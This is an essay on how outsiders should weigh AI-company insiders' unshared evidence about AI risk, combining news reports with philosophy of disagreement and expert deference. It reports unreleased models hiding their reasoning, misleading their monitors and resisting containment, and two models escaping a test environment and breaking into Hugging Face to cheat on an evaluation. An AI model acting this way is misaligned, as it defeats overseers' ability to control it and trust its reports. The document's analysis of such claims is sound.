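# Private evidence claimed by AI company insiders in disputes about AI risk

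## What insiders claim to know, and why it matters to the dispute

Employees and executives of AI companies sometimes support a claim about the dangers of AI by pointing to systems or test results that nobody outside the company can examine. This is private evidence, meaning that one party to a dispute has it and has not shown it to the other. In a prominent example, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported on arguments inside OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the competing Claude models. More than two dozen people familiar with those arguments had spoken to Axios.

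According to these sources, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have put on the market. They said the models have been difficult, and at times impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. They also described models that hide their reasoning or mislead the people monitoring them about it. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built on them, though Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of the Axios article, adds that researchers see risks in internal use as well.

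Mills published no transcripts of the models' behaviour, no measurements and no names. Mills did not say how many people "many employees" meant, and the sources included people outside the two companies as well as inside them. The one researcher Mills quoted directly predicted that if developers go on until the models are smarter than people, the models "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Someone who had never seen an unreleased model could have made that prediction. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia pointed out that nobody can independently assess how large the threat is while the characteristics of these models stay secret.

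There is public evidence for some of what the sources described. Mills pointed to an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical proofs. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that OpenAI had acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The proofs support the claim that the unreleased models are powerful, and the attack shows that at least one set of controls failed. Neither settles whether the companies could make such models safe enough to release, which is the basis of the employees' alarm.

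In the replies Mills printed, the companies neither confirmed nor disputed the sources' account. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also mentioned a delay to the pretraining (initial training stage) of a recent model.

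Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the training of its next model. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that he still thought it possible to build AI safely, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. Hours later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*.

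### What the dispute is about, and who is in it

OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing for four of the possible dangers, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop them. Automated research and development means AI doing the work that produces better AI.

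Behind the arguments about each danger lie disagreements of three kinds, and private evidence enters into all of them.

- **What present systems can do.** In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed the existence of an unreleased "Model 2", with a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that staff used it heavily for coding and other work, and that the gain was smaller than the one between two earlier Anthropic models. Outsiders learned that the model exists and roughly how it compares, but they could not try it.
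- **How fast the systems are improving.** METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.
- **Whether developers can keep the systems safe.** Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", that is, behaviour at odds with what their developers intend. In the same period, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its own safety framework.

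People can agree about capabilities and still disagree about safety. Someone may accept that an unreleased model proves hard theorems but still expect ordinary engineering to keep it under control. Mills's sources disagreed in roughly this way, and some of them worked at the companies concerned.

An insider is a current or former employee or executive of a frontier developer who has seen non-public information about its systems. An outsider is anyone who judges AI risk without access to that information, including independent researchers, officials and the public. A professor of machine learning who lacks this access is an outsider, even though they may understand the technology better than most employees, and so is an employee who has seen nothing confidential. How far ahead their access puts insiders probably differs from one team to the next.

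Some insiders speak anonymously, as most of Mills's sources did, while others put their names to a warning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", and that the researcher Jacob Coxon announced the same week that he was leaving Anthropic. In February, Axios (2026) had already described experts at several AI companies quitting in protest or going public with their concerns. METR is a third-party assessor, so its researchers don't fit neatly into either group. They work outside Anthropic, but the company let them see internal data so that they could tell others what they found.

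### Disagreement between people with the same evidence

Philosophers who study disagreement usually start from a simpler situation, in which both parties have seen the same things. The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people at dinner can all see the bill, and they agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the cost evenly. One diner does the sum in his head and is confident that each share is $43. His friend, who has an equally good record at such sums, is just as confident that it is $45. Neither is unusually tired or distracted. Christensen concludes that the first diner should become much less confident of $43 and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

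The two diners are epistemic peers, meaning that each is as likely as the other to be right on the question at hand. People are usually peers because they have equal evidence and equal ability to assess it. The evidence condition requires peers to have the same evidence on the disputed question, or equally good evidence. Gary Gutting introduced the term "epistemic peer" in 1982 for people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly (2006) extended it to require equal exposure to the evidence and arguments that bear on the question.

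Other philosophers use a looser test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists evidence as one of several factors that affect how likely a person is to be right, alongside ability, background knowledge, time spent, attentiveness and bias. Strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another, so two people may be peers even if their evidence differs.

The restaurant case easily meets the evidence condition because the bill is on the table. Suppose instead that only the friend has seen it. She says that the shares come to $45 but will not show anyone the bill, and the other diner has only his memory of the menu. He has to decide how far to trust her, and rechecking his arithmetic will not tell him. An outsider reading Mills's article is in much the same position.

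Philosophers defend two families of views about how to respond to disagreement between peers. One is conciliationism, which says you should move your opinion towards a peer's when you disagree. Its best-known version, the equal weight view, gives a peer's opinion the same weight as your own. On this view, if one peer is 70 percent confident of a claim and the other is 30 percent confident, both should move to 50 percent. They average their confidence, so the diners need not conclude that the shares are $44. Defenders compare people to thermometers. If two equally reliable thermometers show 72 and 75 degrees, they argue, it would be odd to trust the one showing 72 just because you are holding it.

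The equal weight view also includes a rule, called independence, that the reasons for discounting a peer must not come from the disagreement itself. The diner may discount his friend's answer because she drank too much wine, but not because she got $45 and he thinks the answer is $43. The rule also seems fair to apply to disputes about AI, where outsiders may be tempted to conclude that insiders are unreliable simply because they are alarmed, and insiders may be tempted to conclude that outsiders are ignorant simply because they are calm.

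Steadfast views, the rival family, hold that it can be rational to keep one's opinion, and one's confidence in it, after learning that a peer disagrees. Kelly argues that a person's belief is the product of their evidence, so someone who already has that evidence and treats the belief as further evidence counts the same evidence twice. On this view, the diner who has done the sum correctly already has the bill and the arithmetic, and his friend's opinion adds nothing to them. Conciliationists reply that one's own reasoning may have gone wrong, and that a competent person's different answer is a sign that it has.

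Kelly's argument is much weaker when the evidence is private. An outsider who has never seen the test results does not count them twice by giving weight to an insider's word, which may be the only evidence of those results the outsider has.

An insider's statement is testimony, which means one person tells another that something is so, and the telling is taken as a reason to believe it. An outsider also needs higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good other evidence is or how well someone has reasoned from it. For example, an insider's statement that a model escaped its test environment is testimony about the model. The fact that the insider worked on the test, or holds shares in the company, is higher-order evidence about how far to rely on the statement.

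### Deferring or discounting

An outsider can respond to a report of private evidence by deferring to it. The reasoning is that insiders have seen more, and that people who are less well placed to judge should move towards the view of those who are better placed. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* presents this principle as the easy part of the subject and disagreement between peers as the hard part. Some politicians reacted to the Axios article along these lines. Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until the following year. Representative Greg Casar wanted more than second-hand alarm and said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

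Deferring to insiders is difficult because they disagree. An outsider who defers to those who think control is a fixable problem will support different policies from one who defers to those who want training to end. The sources agreed that the models are very capable and that the companies do not yet control them reliably, but each group drew broader conclusions from this.

The alternative is to discount the report because nobody outside can check it and the people making it have interests at stake. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's six-week delay, arguing that no outsider saw the original start date or will see the new one, so the company is the only source for both. It still accepts that the schedule had changed in some way, because the company had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

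Outsiders have interests too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers depend on, has called such fears a distraction, although he also said that the labs would have to shut if their models proved unsafe. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, allowed in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that some of the alarm might be public relations, but thought that some of it reflected genuine fear.

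The public can always suspend judgement, but officials have less room to do so, because while they are undecided about whether to act, they are not acting. A legislator who waits for the evidence to come out lets the companies decide in the meantime what to train and release, but acting on the insiders' word may mean imposing a burdensome restriction because of claims that turn out to be wrong. Officials are in the position of what the philosopher Alvin Goldman calls the novice, who must choose among experts without being able to judge their subject. Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree, what qualified third parties say of them, their interests and biases, and their past record. Secrecy makes the arguments much less useful as a guide, since an argument is hard to assess when its main premise is a test result that outsiders can't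 see, so they have to depend more on the other four.

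## Whether unshared evidence ends peerhood, and what replaces it

Most of what philosophers say about responding to disagreement applies to peers. Someone who would rather not change their mind about AI can therefore object that private evidence has put an end to peerhood. The argument has four steps:

1. Two people are epistemic peers on a question only if they have equal evidence about it.
2. An insider has evidence that an outsider lacks.
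3. So the insider and the outsider are not peers.
4. So neither owes the other the concession that peers owe, and each may keep their own opinion.

An employee who has watched a model mislead its monitors can use this argument to ignore a professor who has not, and the professor can use it to ignore the employee, whose evidence she cannot examine. Whether the first three steps hold depends on what "peer" means. The last step does not follow from them without the further assumption that people have to give way only to their peers.

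### Equal evidence or an equal chance of being right

The first step follows directly from Kelly's requirement, in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), that peers have equal exposure to the evidence. Catherine Elgin also requires them to have the same training and background assumptions.

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) says that you count a friend as your peer on a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. He admits that this is not the usual definition, but points out that it would be odd to call someone your peer on a claim, however intelligent and well informed she was, if you expected her to be wrong whenever you disagreed.

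An engineer who joined an AI company last year might have read the logs of a failed containment test, while an outside researcher who has studied such failures for ten years has not. If they disagree about whether the failure will happen again, she may reasonably think that her experience makes up for the missing logs and that each of them is as likely to be right as the other. She then counts him as a peer by Elga's definition but cannot by Kelly's. If they disagree about what the model did during the test, he is far ahead of her on either definition. Elga's definition is more useful here because the outsider has to judge how much the missing evidence matters to the particular question in order to apply it.

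Hardly anyone meets the stricter definition, which is another problem with it. Nathan King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, describes two philosophers, Mike and Keith, who trained at similar schools, published on the same problem and argued about it for years at conferences and by letter. The arguments they know overlap, but each knows some that the other does not. To find a pair with the same evidence, King has to imagine two people who read the same books and journals, go to the same conferences, and log the hours they spend thinking about the question until their logs match. Equal evidence is rarer still if it includes intuitions, experiences and background beliefs as well as arguments. People also need to be equally good at assessing the evidence, and to have good reason to think that they are.

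King defends this strict standard against the objection that small differences in evidence should not matter. In King's example, two detectives, Holmes and Mason, share all their evidence except the clue that proves the defendant guilty, which only Holmes has. A relaxed definition would make them peers, but Holmes can obviously go on believing in the defendant's guilt when Mason disagrees. Relaxing the definition makes peers more common, but it also makes it less clear that peers must give way to each other.

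Two outside researchers who have read mostly the same published papers on AI would also fail the strict test. If failing it excused people from taking each other's opinions seriously, it would excuse nearly everyone in nearly every complicated dispute, whether or not anyone was keeping secrets. King thinks disagreement can undermine a belief even when people fail the test, because it is often unclear whether your own evidence and judgement are better than the other person's. He suggests a principle that a sceptic could use: if you know someone disagrees with you, and you have no reason to think yourself better placed to be right, it is not rational to hold your belief. An outsider who knows that employees have seen test results she has not would need to find such a reason elsewhere.

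### Why the less informed should defer more

Elga completely defers to his local weather forecaster. If she gives a 60 percent chance of rain, so does he. They are not peers because she has all of his information about the weather and more, which is also why he adopts her opinion. A rule that let him concede nothing because she knew more than he did would be mistaken.

Elga's version of the equal weight view already covers such cases. On this view, when an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given yourself beforehand, taking account of the circumstances but setting aside your own reasoning on the disputed point. If you know that your friend cannot think straight in hot weather, and you expect her to be the mistaken one in 80 percent of your disagreements on hot days, you should be 80 percent confident that she is wrong when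 you disagree on a hot day.

The same rule can work in the insider's favour. Suppose that, before any disagreement, an outsider expects the people who tested an unreleased model to be right nine times in ten when he and they disagree about what it can do. If they then disagree, he should be 90 percent confident that they are right, whereas with a peer he would be only 50 percent confident.

An outsider can still resist an insider's conclusion. She may doubt that the evidence exists, that it bears on the question, or that the insider is honest or has interpreted it well. But she needs reasons for these doubts, and the fact that she and the insider are not peers is not itself one.

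Elga allows one more reason not to treat an opponent as a peer, and it matters a good deal for disputes about AI. He imagines two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum, Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have already discussed souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of it. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she does not expect Beth to be right about it. If she also sets aside the related questions, she loses so much of her moral outlook that she has no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is. The equal weight view then does not determine whether she should move toward Beth's position.

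A sceptic who thinks AI companies have misjudged how language models work, how quickly they improve and how well people can supervise them is in Ann's position on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but not on whether a particular model hid its reasoning in a particular test. He can set aside his beliefs about the future of AI and still judge sensibly whether the people who ran the test would know. He therefore has much stronger reason to defer to insiders about what they observed than about what they expect to follow from it.

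People sometimes disagree even about what it takes to know the answer. Martin (2020), in *What does determining that a disagreement is not a 'peer disagreement' mean?*, argues that you can assess an opponent's capacity to know something only when the conditions for knowing it are not in dispute. An employee may think that nobody can judge the danger of the newest models without having worked with them, while a historian of technology may think that people who work with them every day are the worst placed to judge. If either says that the other is "not my peer", this may only restate their disagreement without giving an independent reason for settling it.

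### Evidence withheld and evidence nobody can share

The owner of private evidence could usually share it. A company could publish its test scores and transcripts of its models' behaviour, even if it has good reasons not to, and an employee could describe them if their contract and the law allowed it. Philosophers have also discussed a stranger kind of private evidence, which its owner could not share even if they wanted to.

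The best-known example comes from Peter van Inwagen, who believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the idea that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, whom he greatly admired, disagreed. Lewis knew and understood every argument van Inwagen could offer, so van Inwagen could not explain the disagreement by saying Lewis had missed something. This left him thinking that he must have some "incommunicable insight" that Lewis lacked. An insight can be incommunicable in this sense even if it could in principle be put into words, as long as the person who has it cannot do so at the time.

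Van Inwagen saw that incommunicable insight was an awkward thing to rely on. *Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a passage in which he raises the problem. If philosophers may count such insight as evidence, they would have no particular reason to deny that religious believers have insights that support their beliefs in the same way.

Richard Feldman gave the standard reply in "Reasonable Religious Disagreements" (2007). People who have not yet compared their evidence, he argues, may both be reasonable in holding different views. Once they reach full disclosure, meaning they have discussed the question thoroughly and held nothing back, they cannot both reasonably keep those views. If someone objects that each still has a private insight, Feldman answers that each now knows about the other's insight too, and neither can prefer their own merely because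 it is theirs. This answer relies on his principle that evidence of evidence is evidence.

The reply works differently when a company withholds evidence, because one party is preventing full disclosure. Feldman's argument gives the outsider no reason to think that both sides are equally well placed, and it doesn't entitle the insider to expect the agreement that showing the evidence would bring. Until the evidence is shared, it may be reasonable for them to disagree because they are responding to different evidence.

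An insider may also rely on a feel for a new model, an impression that builds up over weeks of use and that no set of scores captures. Most of this feel is withheld evidence, in the sense that an outsider might well form the same impression if the company gave her a month with the model. The company could therefore share it by giving access instead of an explanation. The insider may be as unable to explain the impression as van Inwagen was to explain his insight, but Lewis had already heard everything van Inwagen had to offer, while the outsider has not used the model.

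An outsider can also test a skill that its owner cannot explain. King gives the example of a caddie who reads short putts better than the golfer he works for, though the golfer scores higher on intelligence tests. The caddie may not know how he can tell that a putt will turn left, but anyone can check his prediction by watching the ball. An AI company could similarly give employees fifty new tasks and, before running a model on them, ask the employees to write down which ones it will fail. If they did much better than people who had seen only the model's published scores, outsiders would have reason to trust their intuition about the model on tasks of that kind.

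Some of the feeling might remain after all this. An employee may sense that a model has started to want things, or that something about it will go badly wrong at the next step up in capability. People who have used the same public models for years still disagree about such matters, so more access would probably not end the disagreement. Feldman's reply applies in full here. The sceptic has a feeling too, perhaps from having watched earlier predictions about AI fail, and neither person can dismiss the other's feeling just because it isn't their own.

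### More information or better judgement

Deferring to someone can mean trusting their information, their judgement or both. Ned Hall's *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), on how rational people should respond to objective chances, separates the two. You defer to a database expert because she has more information than you, and to an analyst expert because she is better at working out what a given body of information supports. A person can be one without the other. Elga's weather forecaster still has all her data when she is drunk, but Elga should no longer simply adopt her opinion.

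Someone who ran a failed containment test at an AI company is a database expert on what happened in it. Judging whether the failure means that nobody could make the model safe may require knowledge of security engineering or statistics that this person lacks. Many of the best analysts work outside the companies and lack the data. Some company scientists are probably both kinds of expert on the questions closest to their own work. Outsiders should not assume that this expertise extends to questions such as how governments will react or how an economy would adapt.

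For a database expert who reasons competently and knows everything you know, the rule is simple. Write *H* for the disputed claim, *P* for the outsider's probabilities and *P′* for the insider's:

*P*(*H*, given that the insider has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*)

In words, if the insider is 60 percent confident of the claim, the outsider should be 60 percent confident too.

The rule breaks down when the outsider also knows something that the insider does not. Elga illustrates this with a man who has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. His forecaster, who doesn't know, puts the chance of rain at 5 percent. He would be wrong to adopt her figure, and also wrong to ignore her, since she understands the weather and he does not. He should believe what she would believe if he told her about the clouds. With *X* for the outsider's extra information, the rule becomes:

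*P*(*H*, given that the insider has *P′*) = *P′*(*H*, given *X*)

In Elga's terms, someone who follows the first rule treats the adviser as an "expert", and someone who follows the amended rule treats her as a "guru". Someone who treats an adviser as a guru still defers completely to her judgement, but not to her actual opinion, because she formed it with too little information.

Suppose an insider is 60 percent confident that nobody could control a certain model after its release. Unknown to the insider, an outside researcher has just finished a successful trial of a new monitoring method. Suppose also that, given everything the insider has seen, this success is three times as likely if the model is controllable as if it is not. The insider's 60 percent equals odds of 3 to 2 that the model is uncontrollable. Dividing by three gives odds of 1 to 2, or about 33 percent. The researcher should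 adopt that figure, rather than the insider's 60 percent or an average of 60 percent and her own earlier estimate.

The answer would be different if the insider had already seen similar methods fail on this very model. The outsider's result might then leave the figure at 60 percent. She can't tell which situation she is in from the number alone, so she has to ask what the insider would think if her result were true. Insiders can often answer this without revealing secrets, so it is a good question for a legislator to ask at a hearing. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, points out that standard mathematical models of deference can't represent the insider's answer because they deal only with plain statements such as "60 percent". He proposes a model in which the expert's statement directly limits what the listener may believe afterwards, and a conditional statement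 can do that as well as a plain one. His model does not resolve contradictions between experts, which is a serious gap when insiders disagree.

There are other reasons to be careful with the simple rule. Roussos explains that deferring to a forecaster means treating her as calibrated, meaning that the things she calls 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. Weather forecasters make enough forecasts for others to check this, but nobody has a long list of past cases in which a new kind of AI did or did not escape human control. Deferring may still be better than guessing, since a poorly calibrated expert can be more accurate than a listener who knows nothing. Elga adds that hardly anyone deserves complete deference, since he would conclude that even his weather forecaster had gone mad if she announced that it would rain eggplants.

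If an insider is well informed but a poor analyst, the outsider should want facts from them more than conclusions. Useful facts include what the model did, how often it did it and what instructions it had. Mills reported that employees had lost confidence in a safe release, but this is a conclusion, and an outsider can use it only by trusting the employees' judgement. A plain account of one failed test would have told the reader less about how employees feel, but it would have provided facts, which insiders definitely have more of than outsiders.

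### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

An outsider who has decided that an insider is better placed must still decide what to do with her own reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues in *Epistemic Authority* (2012) that the outsider should stop relying on them. On Zagzebski's view, the fact that an authority believes something is a reason that replaces your other reasons for and against it, rather than one you weigh alongside them. Philosophers call this preemption. Zagzebski adapted it from Joseph Raz's account of practical authority, on which a legitimate order replaces your reasoning about what to do.

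She argues that you should treat someone as an authority only if you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out yourself. If so, you will do worse whenever you let your own reasoning overrule them. Suppose an authority answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a listener answers 70 percent correctly, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the authority is right about 79 percent of the time.

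With the same numbers, a listener who replaces her own opinion with the authority's will be 90 percent confident in everything the authority tells her. But she should be only 79 percent confident when her own reasoning points the other way, and about 95 percent confident when it agrees. Her reasoning should therefore affect how confident she is, though not which side she takes. Confidence often matters a great deal in decisions about AI, because an official might accept an expensive restriction if a disaster were 20 percent likely but reject it if the disaster were 2 percent likely.

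Jennifer Lackey objects to preemption for a different reason. She thinks we should treat experts as advisers, whose opinions we weigh together with everything else we know. If a follower has put all her own reasons aside, she has no way to recognise when a trusted authority says something outrageous. In later work Lackey discusses predatory experts, who abuse the trust their standing brings. Defenders of preemption answer that an authority's belief replaces only your reasons about the question itself, so you keep any reasons you have for doubting the authority. This helps when the doubts come from elsewhere, such as evidence that the person has lied before, but it helps less in Elga's eggplant case, where the only sign that the forecaster has gone wrong is what the listener already knows about rain.

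Insiders with private evidence fit the role of authority rather badly. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out Christoph Jäger's definition, on which an authority must be substantially better placed than you to know about the subject and "able, and prepared, to help" you reach your own goals in learning about it. An insider who announces an alarming conclusion and then refuses every question may meet the first condition but not the second. *Epistemic Deference to AI* also treats authority as relative to the listener but holds experts to an absolute standard, so an insider may count as an authority for the public without being an expert. Insiders may well know more than anyone else about whether people could control an AI much more capable than themselves, and still not know enough to be experts on it.

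Officials have a further reason to keep using their own judgment, since they have to explain their decisions to others. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes a strong form of deference, which he associates with Zagzebski, from a weaker one. He argues that only the weaker form suits the courts, or any other setting where people can publicly justify their reliance on experts. The weaker form also seems to suit a minister who wants to restrict AI training. She can tell voters that several engineers reported the same failure and that it fits what researchers have found in public models. She would find it much harder to defend a policy by saying that she gave up her own view because people at an AI company told her to.

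Lackey's approach is better for private evidence. Replacing your own reasons with an authority's judgment makes most sense when the authority has already considered those reasons, as a doctor has usually considered the symptoms that worry you. An insider cannot have considered an outsider's unpublished result, or an objection that nobody has put to them. For an outsider with no relevant knowledge of her own, the two approaches give almost the same result, because she has little to weigh.

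### When an insider may dismiss an outsider

The argument from unequal evidence is stronger when an insider uses it. Holmes does not have to defer to Mason, who has not seen the clue. Similarly, an employee who has read the logs of a model deceiving its monitors does not have to doubt that it happened just because a professor finds it implausible.

This is reasonable because the professor would probably change her mind if she saw the logs. Elga's amended rule applies to the insider as much as to the outsider. If the professor's judgement is good, the insider should ask what she would believe if she had the insider's extra information. Suppose she now thinks there is a 10 percent chance that current models deliberately deceive people. If the logs would raise this to 90 percent, her present doubts give the insider no reason to reconsider. But suppose she would read the logs and conclude that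 the test instructions had led the model to play a role. Then the two would still disagree about what the evidence shows after she had seen all of it, so the insider cannot dismiss her view by pointing to the logs. If she is as good a judge of such evidence as the insider, the insider should give her reading as much weight as their own.

Only insiders can run this check, because an outsider does not know what she has not seen, but they may not run it very well. In late 1968, Daniel Ellsberg warned Henry Kissinger about this problem as Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg had worked at the Pentagon with highly classified information and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He recounts the conversation in his memoir *Secrets* (2002).

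Ellsberg told Kissinger that he would soon receive a batch of clearances above top secret. He would first feel exhilarated, then almost at once feel like a fool for having written and talked about these subjects for years without knowing such information existed. After a couple of weeks he would get used to having it and start to think that everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to see that secret information leaves out a great deal and is often wrong.

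In the meantime, Ellsberg said, Kissinger would find it very hard to learn from anyone who lacked the clearances. Whenever such a person advised him, he would wonder whether they would give the same advice if they knew what he knew. Under Elga's rule, a better-informed person should ask this question. Ellsberg said that answering it over and over is so tiring that people give up and stop listening. They also have to hide what they know, so they begin to think about what they want the other person to believe instead of what that person might teach them. Kissinger would end up unable to learn even from people with far more experience of a subject than he had.

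This is one man's account of government secrecy in the 1960s, and AI companies may be different. Their employees read published research, and many have friends and former colleagues outside who work on the same problems. But an employee who knows of an unreleased model much stronger than anything on sale can easily conclude that every outside argument is out of date. An outsider who says that models cannot do a certain kind of mathematics is wrong if an unreleased one has just done it, but an outsider's explanation of why a type of safety test gives misleading results may be right whatever the newest model can do.

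An insider can check whether an outside researcher disagrees only because she has seen less evidence. The insider can describe a hypothetical model that behaved in a certain way in a certain test, without saying whether any real model has done so, and ask her what she would conclude. A detailed question might reveal confidential information, so the company would have to word it carefully.

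## What a report of unseen evidence supports

Outsiders who accept that insiders may know better still have to decide how much an insider's claim should change their minds. Suppose an employee tells a newspaper that internal tests have convinced her that her company's newest model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. If she shows nobody the tests, outsiders have only her statement as evidence that those results exist.

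Let *H* be the claim that the developer has a model with this dangerous capability, and suppose the outsider gave it a probability of 0.2 before the employee spoke. Let *E* be the claim that strong internal results exist. Tests sometimes mislead, so suppose the developer would get such results with probability 0.8 if *H* is true and 0.1 if it is false. Let *R* be the employee's report that she has seen the results, which she would make with probability 0.5 if they exist and 0.1 if they do not. Suppose also that, once we know whether the results exist, whether the model has the capability makes no further difference to how likely she is to report them.

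These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones so precisely, but a reader can use them to work out which features of a report matter and how much.

### Evidence that evidence exists

Feldman holds that evidence of evidence is evidence. *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* words this more carefully as "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P". He illustrates the principle with two detectives who know that only one person committed a crime. One has strong evidence against Lefty, the other has equally strong evidence against Righty, and each reasonably believes their own suspect is guilty. Each then learns that the other has such evidence. Feldman thinks both should suspend judgement, even though neither has seen the other's evidence.

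The principle that evidence of evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim is false as it stands. Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, gives a counterexample. Someone draws a card at random from a pack and John sees which one it is. You learn only that the card is black. This doubles the probability that John has seen the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and if he has seen it, he has conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. You therefore have evidence that John has evidence for an ace. But you have no evidence for an ace, because learning that the card is black also rules out the two red aces. The probability of an ace is still 1 in 13, since 4 of the 52 cards are aces and so are 2 of the 26 black ones.

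Feldman later proposed a weaker version. If you have evidence that someone else has evidence for a claim, then some of your own evidence supports the claim. Fitelson replied that a person who knows only that the card is black has no evidence that supports an ace. Tal and Comesaña (2017), in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, think the weaker version is true but worthless, because almost any evidence includes something that supports almost any claim. In Fitelson's case, anyone who knows that the card is black also knows that it is either black or an ace, and that statement taken alone does raise the probability of an ace, from 1 in 13 to 1 in 7.

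Philosophers have tried two main repairs. Roche (2014), in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, adds a condition about what happens once you know whether the further evidence exists. At that point, the news that pointed you to it must not count against the claim. For the employee's report, the condition has two parts:

*P*(*H*, given *E* and *R*) ≥ *P*(*H*, given *E*)

*P*(*H*, given *R* but not *E*) ≥ *P*(*H*, given no *E*)

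If both parts hold, *R* makes *E* more likely, and *E* makes *H* more likely, then *R* must make *H* more likely. The card case fails the second part. If John has not seen the ace of spades, 3 of the remaining 51 cards are aces, but only 1 of the remaining 25 black cards is an ace.

Roche also describes a more ordinary case, in which the condition holds. Your department head emails you that a meeting is at 4:30 tomorrow, and you then learn that John, a colleague you trust, is confident that it is at 3:30 today. You don't know his reasons. Someone may have changed the time, or the email may have been wrong. His confidence should still make you take 3:30 today more seriously.

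Tal and Comesaña instead distinguish evidence for a particular fact, such as the card's being the ace of spades, from evidence that some fact supports the claim. They argue that only the second kind tends to support the claim itself. It does so even if no one still has the supporting evidence. If every researcher working on a question announced excellent evidence for an answer and then died before explaining it, we would still have reason to believe the answer.

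Their version also needs an exception. Someone might tell you that there is evidence it rained in a certain place a million years ago, but that it didn't rain. Tal and Comesaña therefore require that the news not be a defeater, meaning a further fact that removes the support some evidence would otherwise give. They object that Roche's condition is stricter than necessary, since news can fail it and still support the claim, as when you learn that the card is either the ace of spades or the jack of clubs.

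Roche's 2018 reply, also called *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, gives a case in which the no-defeater condition seems to hold but the news counts against the claim. This time John is always wrong when he is confident without good evidence, and the things he is unsure of are nearly always true. You start out 85 percent sure of the 3:30 meeting. On Roche's figures, learning that John is confident of it should lower that to 81 percent.

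In *On a No Defeat Evidence Principle of Tal and Comesaña*, McCutcheon argues that this case does not meet the exact terms of their principle, but refutes the principle with another case. A lottery machine draws one of five balls, *v*, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, with probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 3/8. The claim is that the ball is *v* or *w*, which has a probability of 1/4. The news that it is *w*, *x* or *y* raises from 3/8 to 1/2 the probability that some true statement would make the claim at least two-thirds likely. The news also isn't a defeater in Tal and Comesaña's sense, but it leaves the probability of the claim at 1/4.

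Roche's version is better for an insider's report because it has no known exceptions and an outsider can apply it by asking how the report might have come about. *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence* (Moretti, 2016) applies it to a very similar case, in which an expert asserts something to a layperson who can't see or perhaps even understand the expert's grounds. Moretti shows that in ordinary cases expert testimony satisfies Roche's condition, so it supports what the expert says. The philosopher John Hardwig had claimed that such testimony is evidence that the expert has evidence, but not evidence for what the expert says. Moretti replies that scientists rely on each other's word all the time, and if Hardwig were right, much of what an expert passes on would rest on no evidence.

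The employee's report also satisfies it, because the report depends on *H* only through *E*. The report raises the probability that the results exist from 0.24 to 0.61, and the results support *H*.

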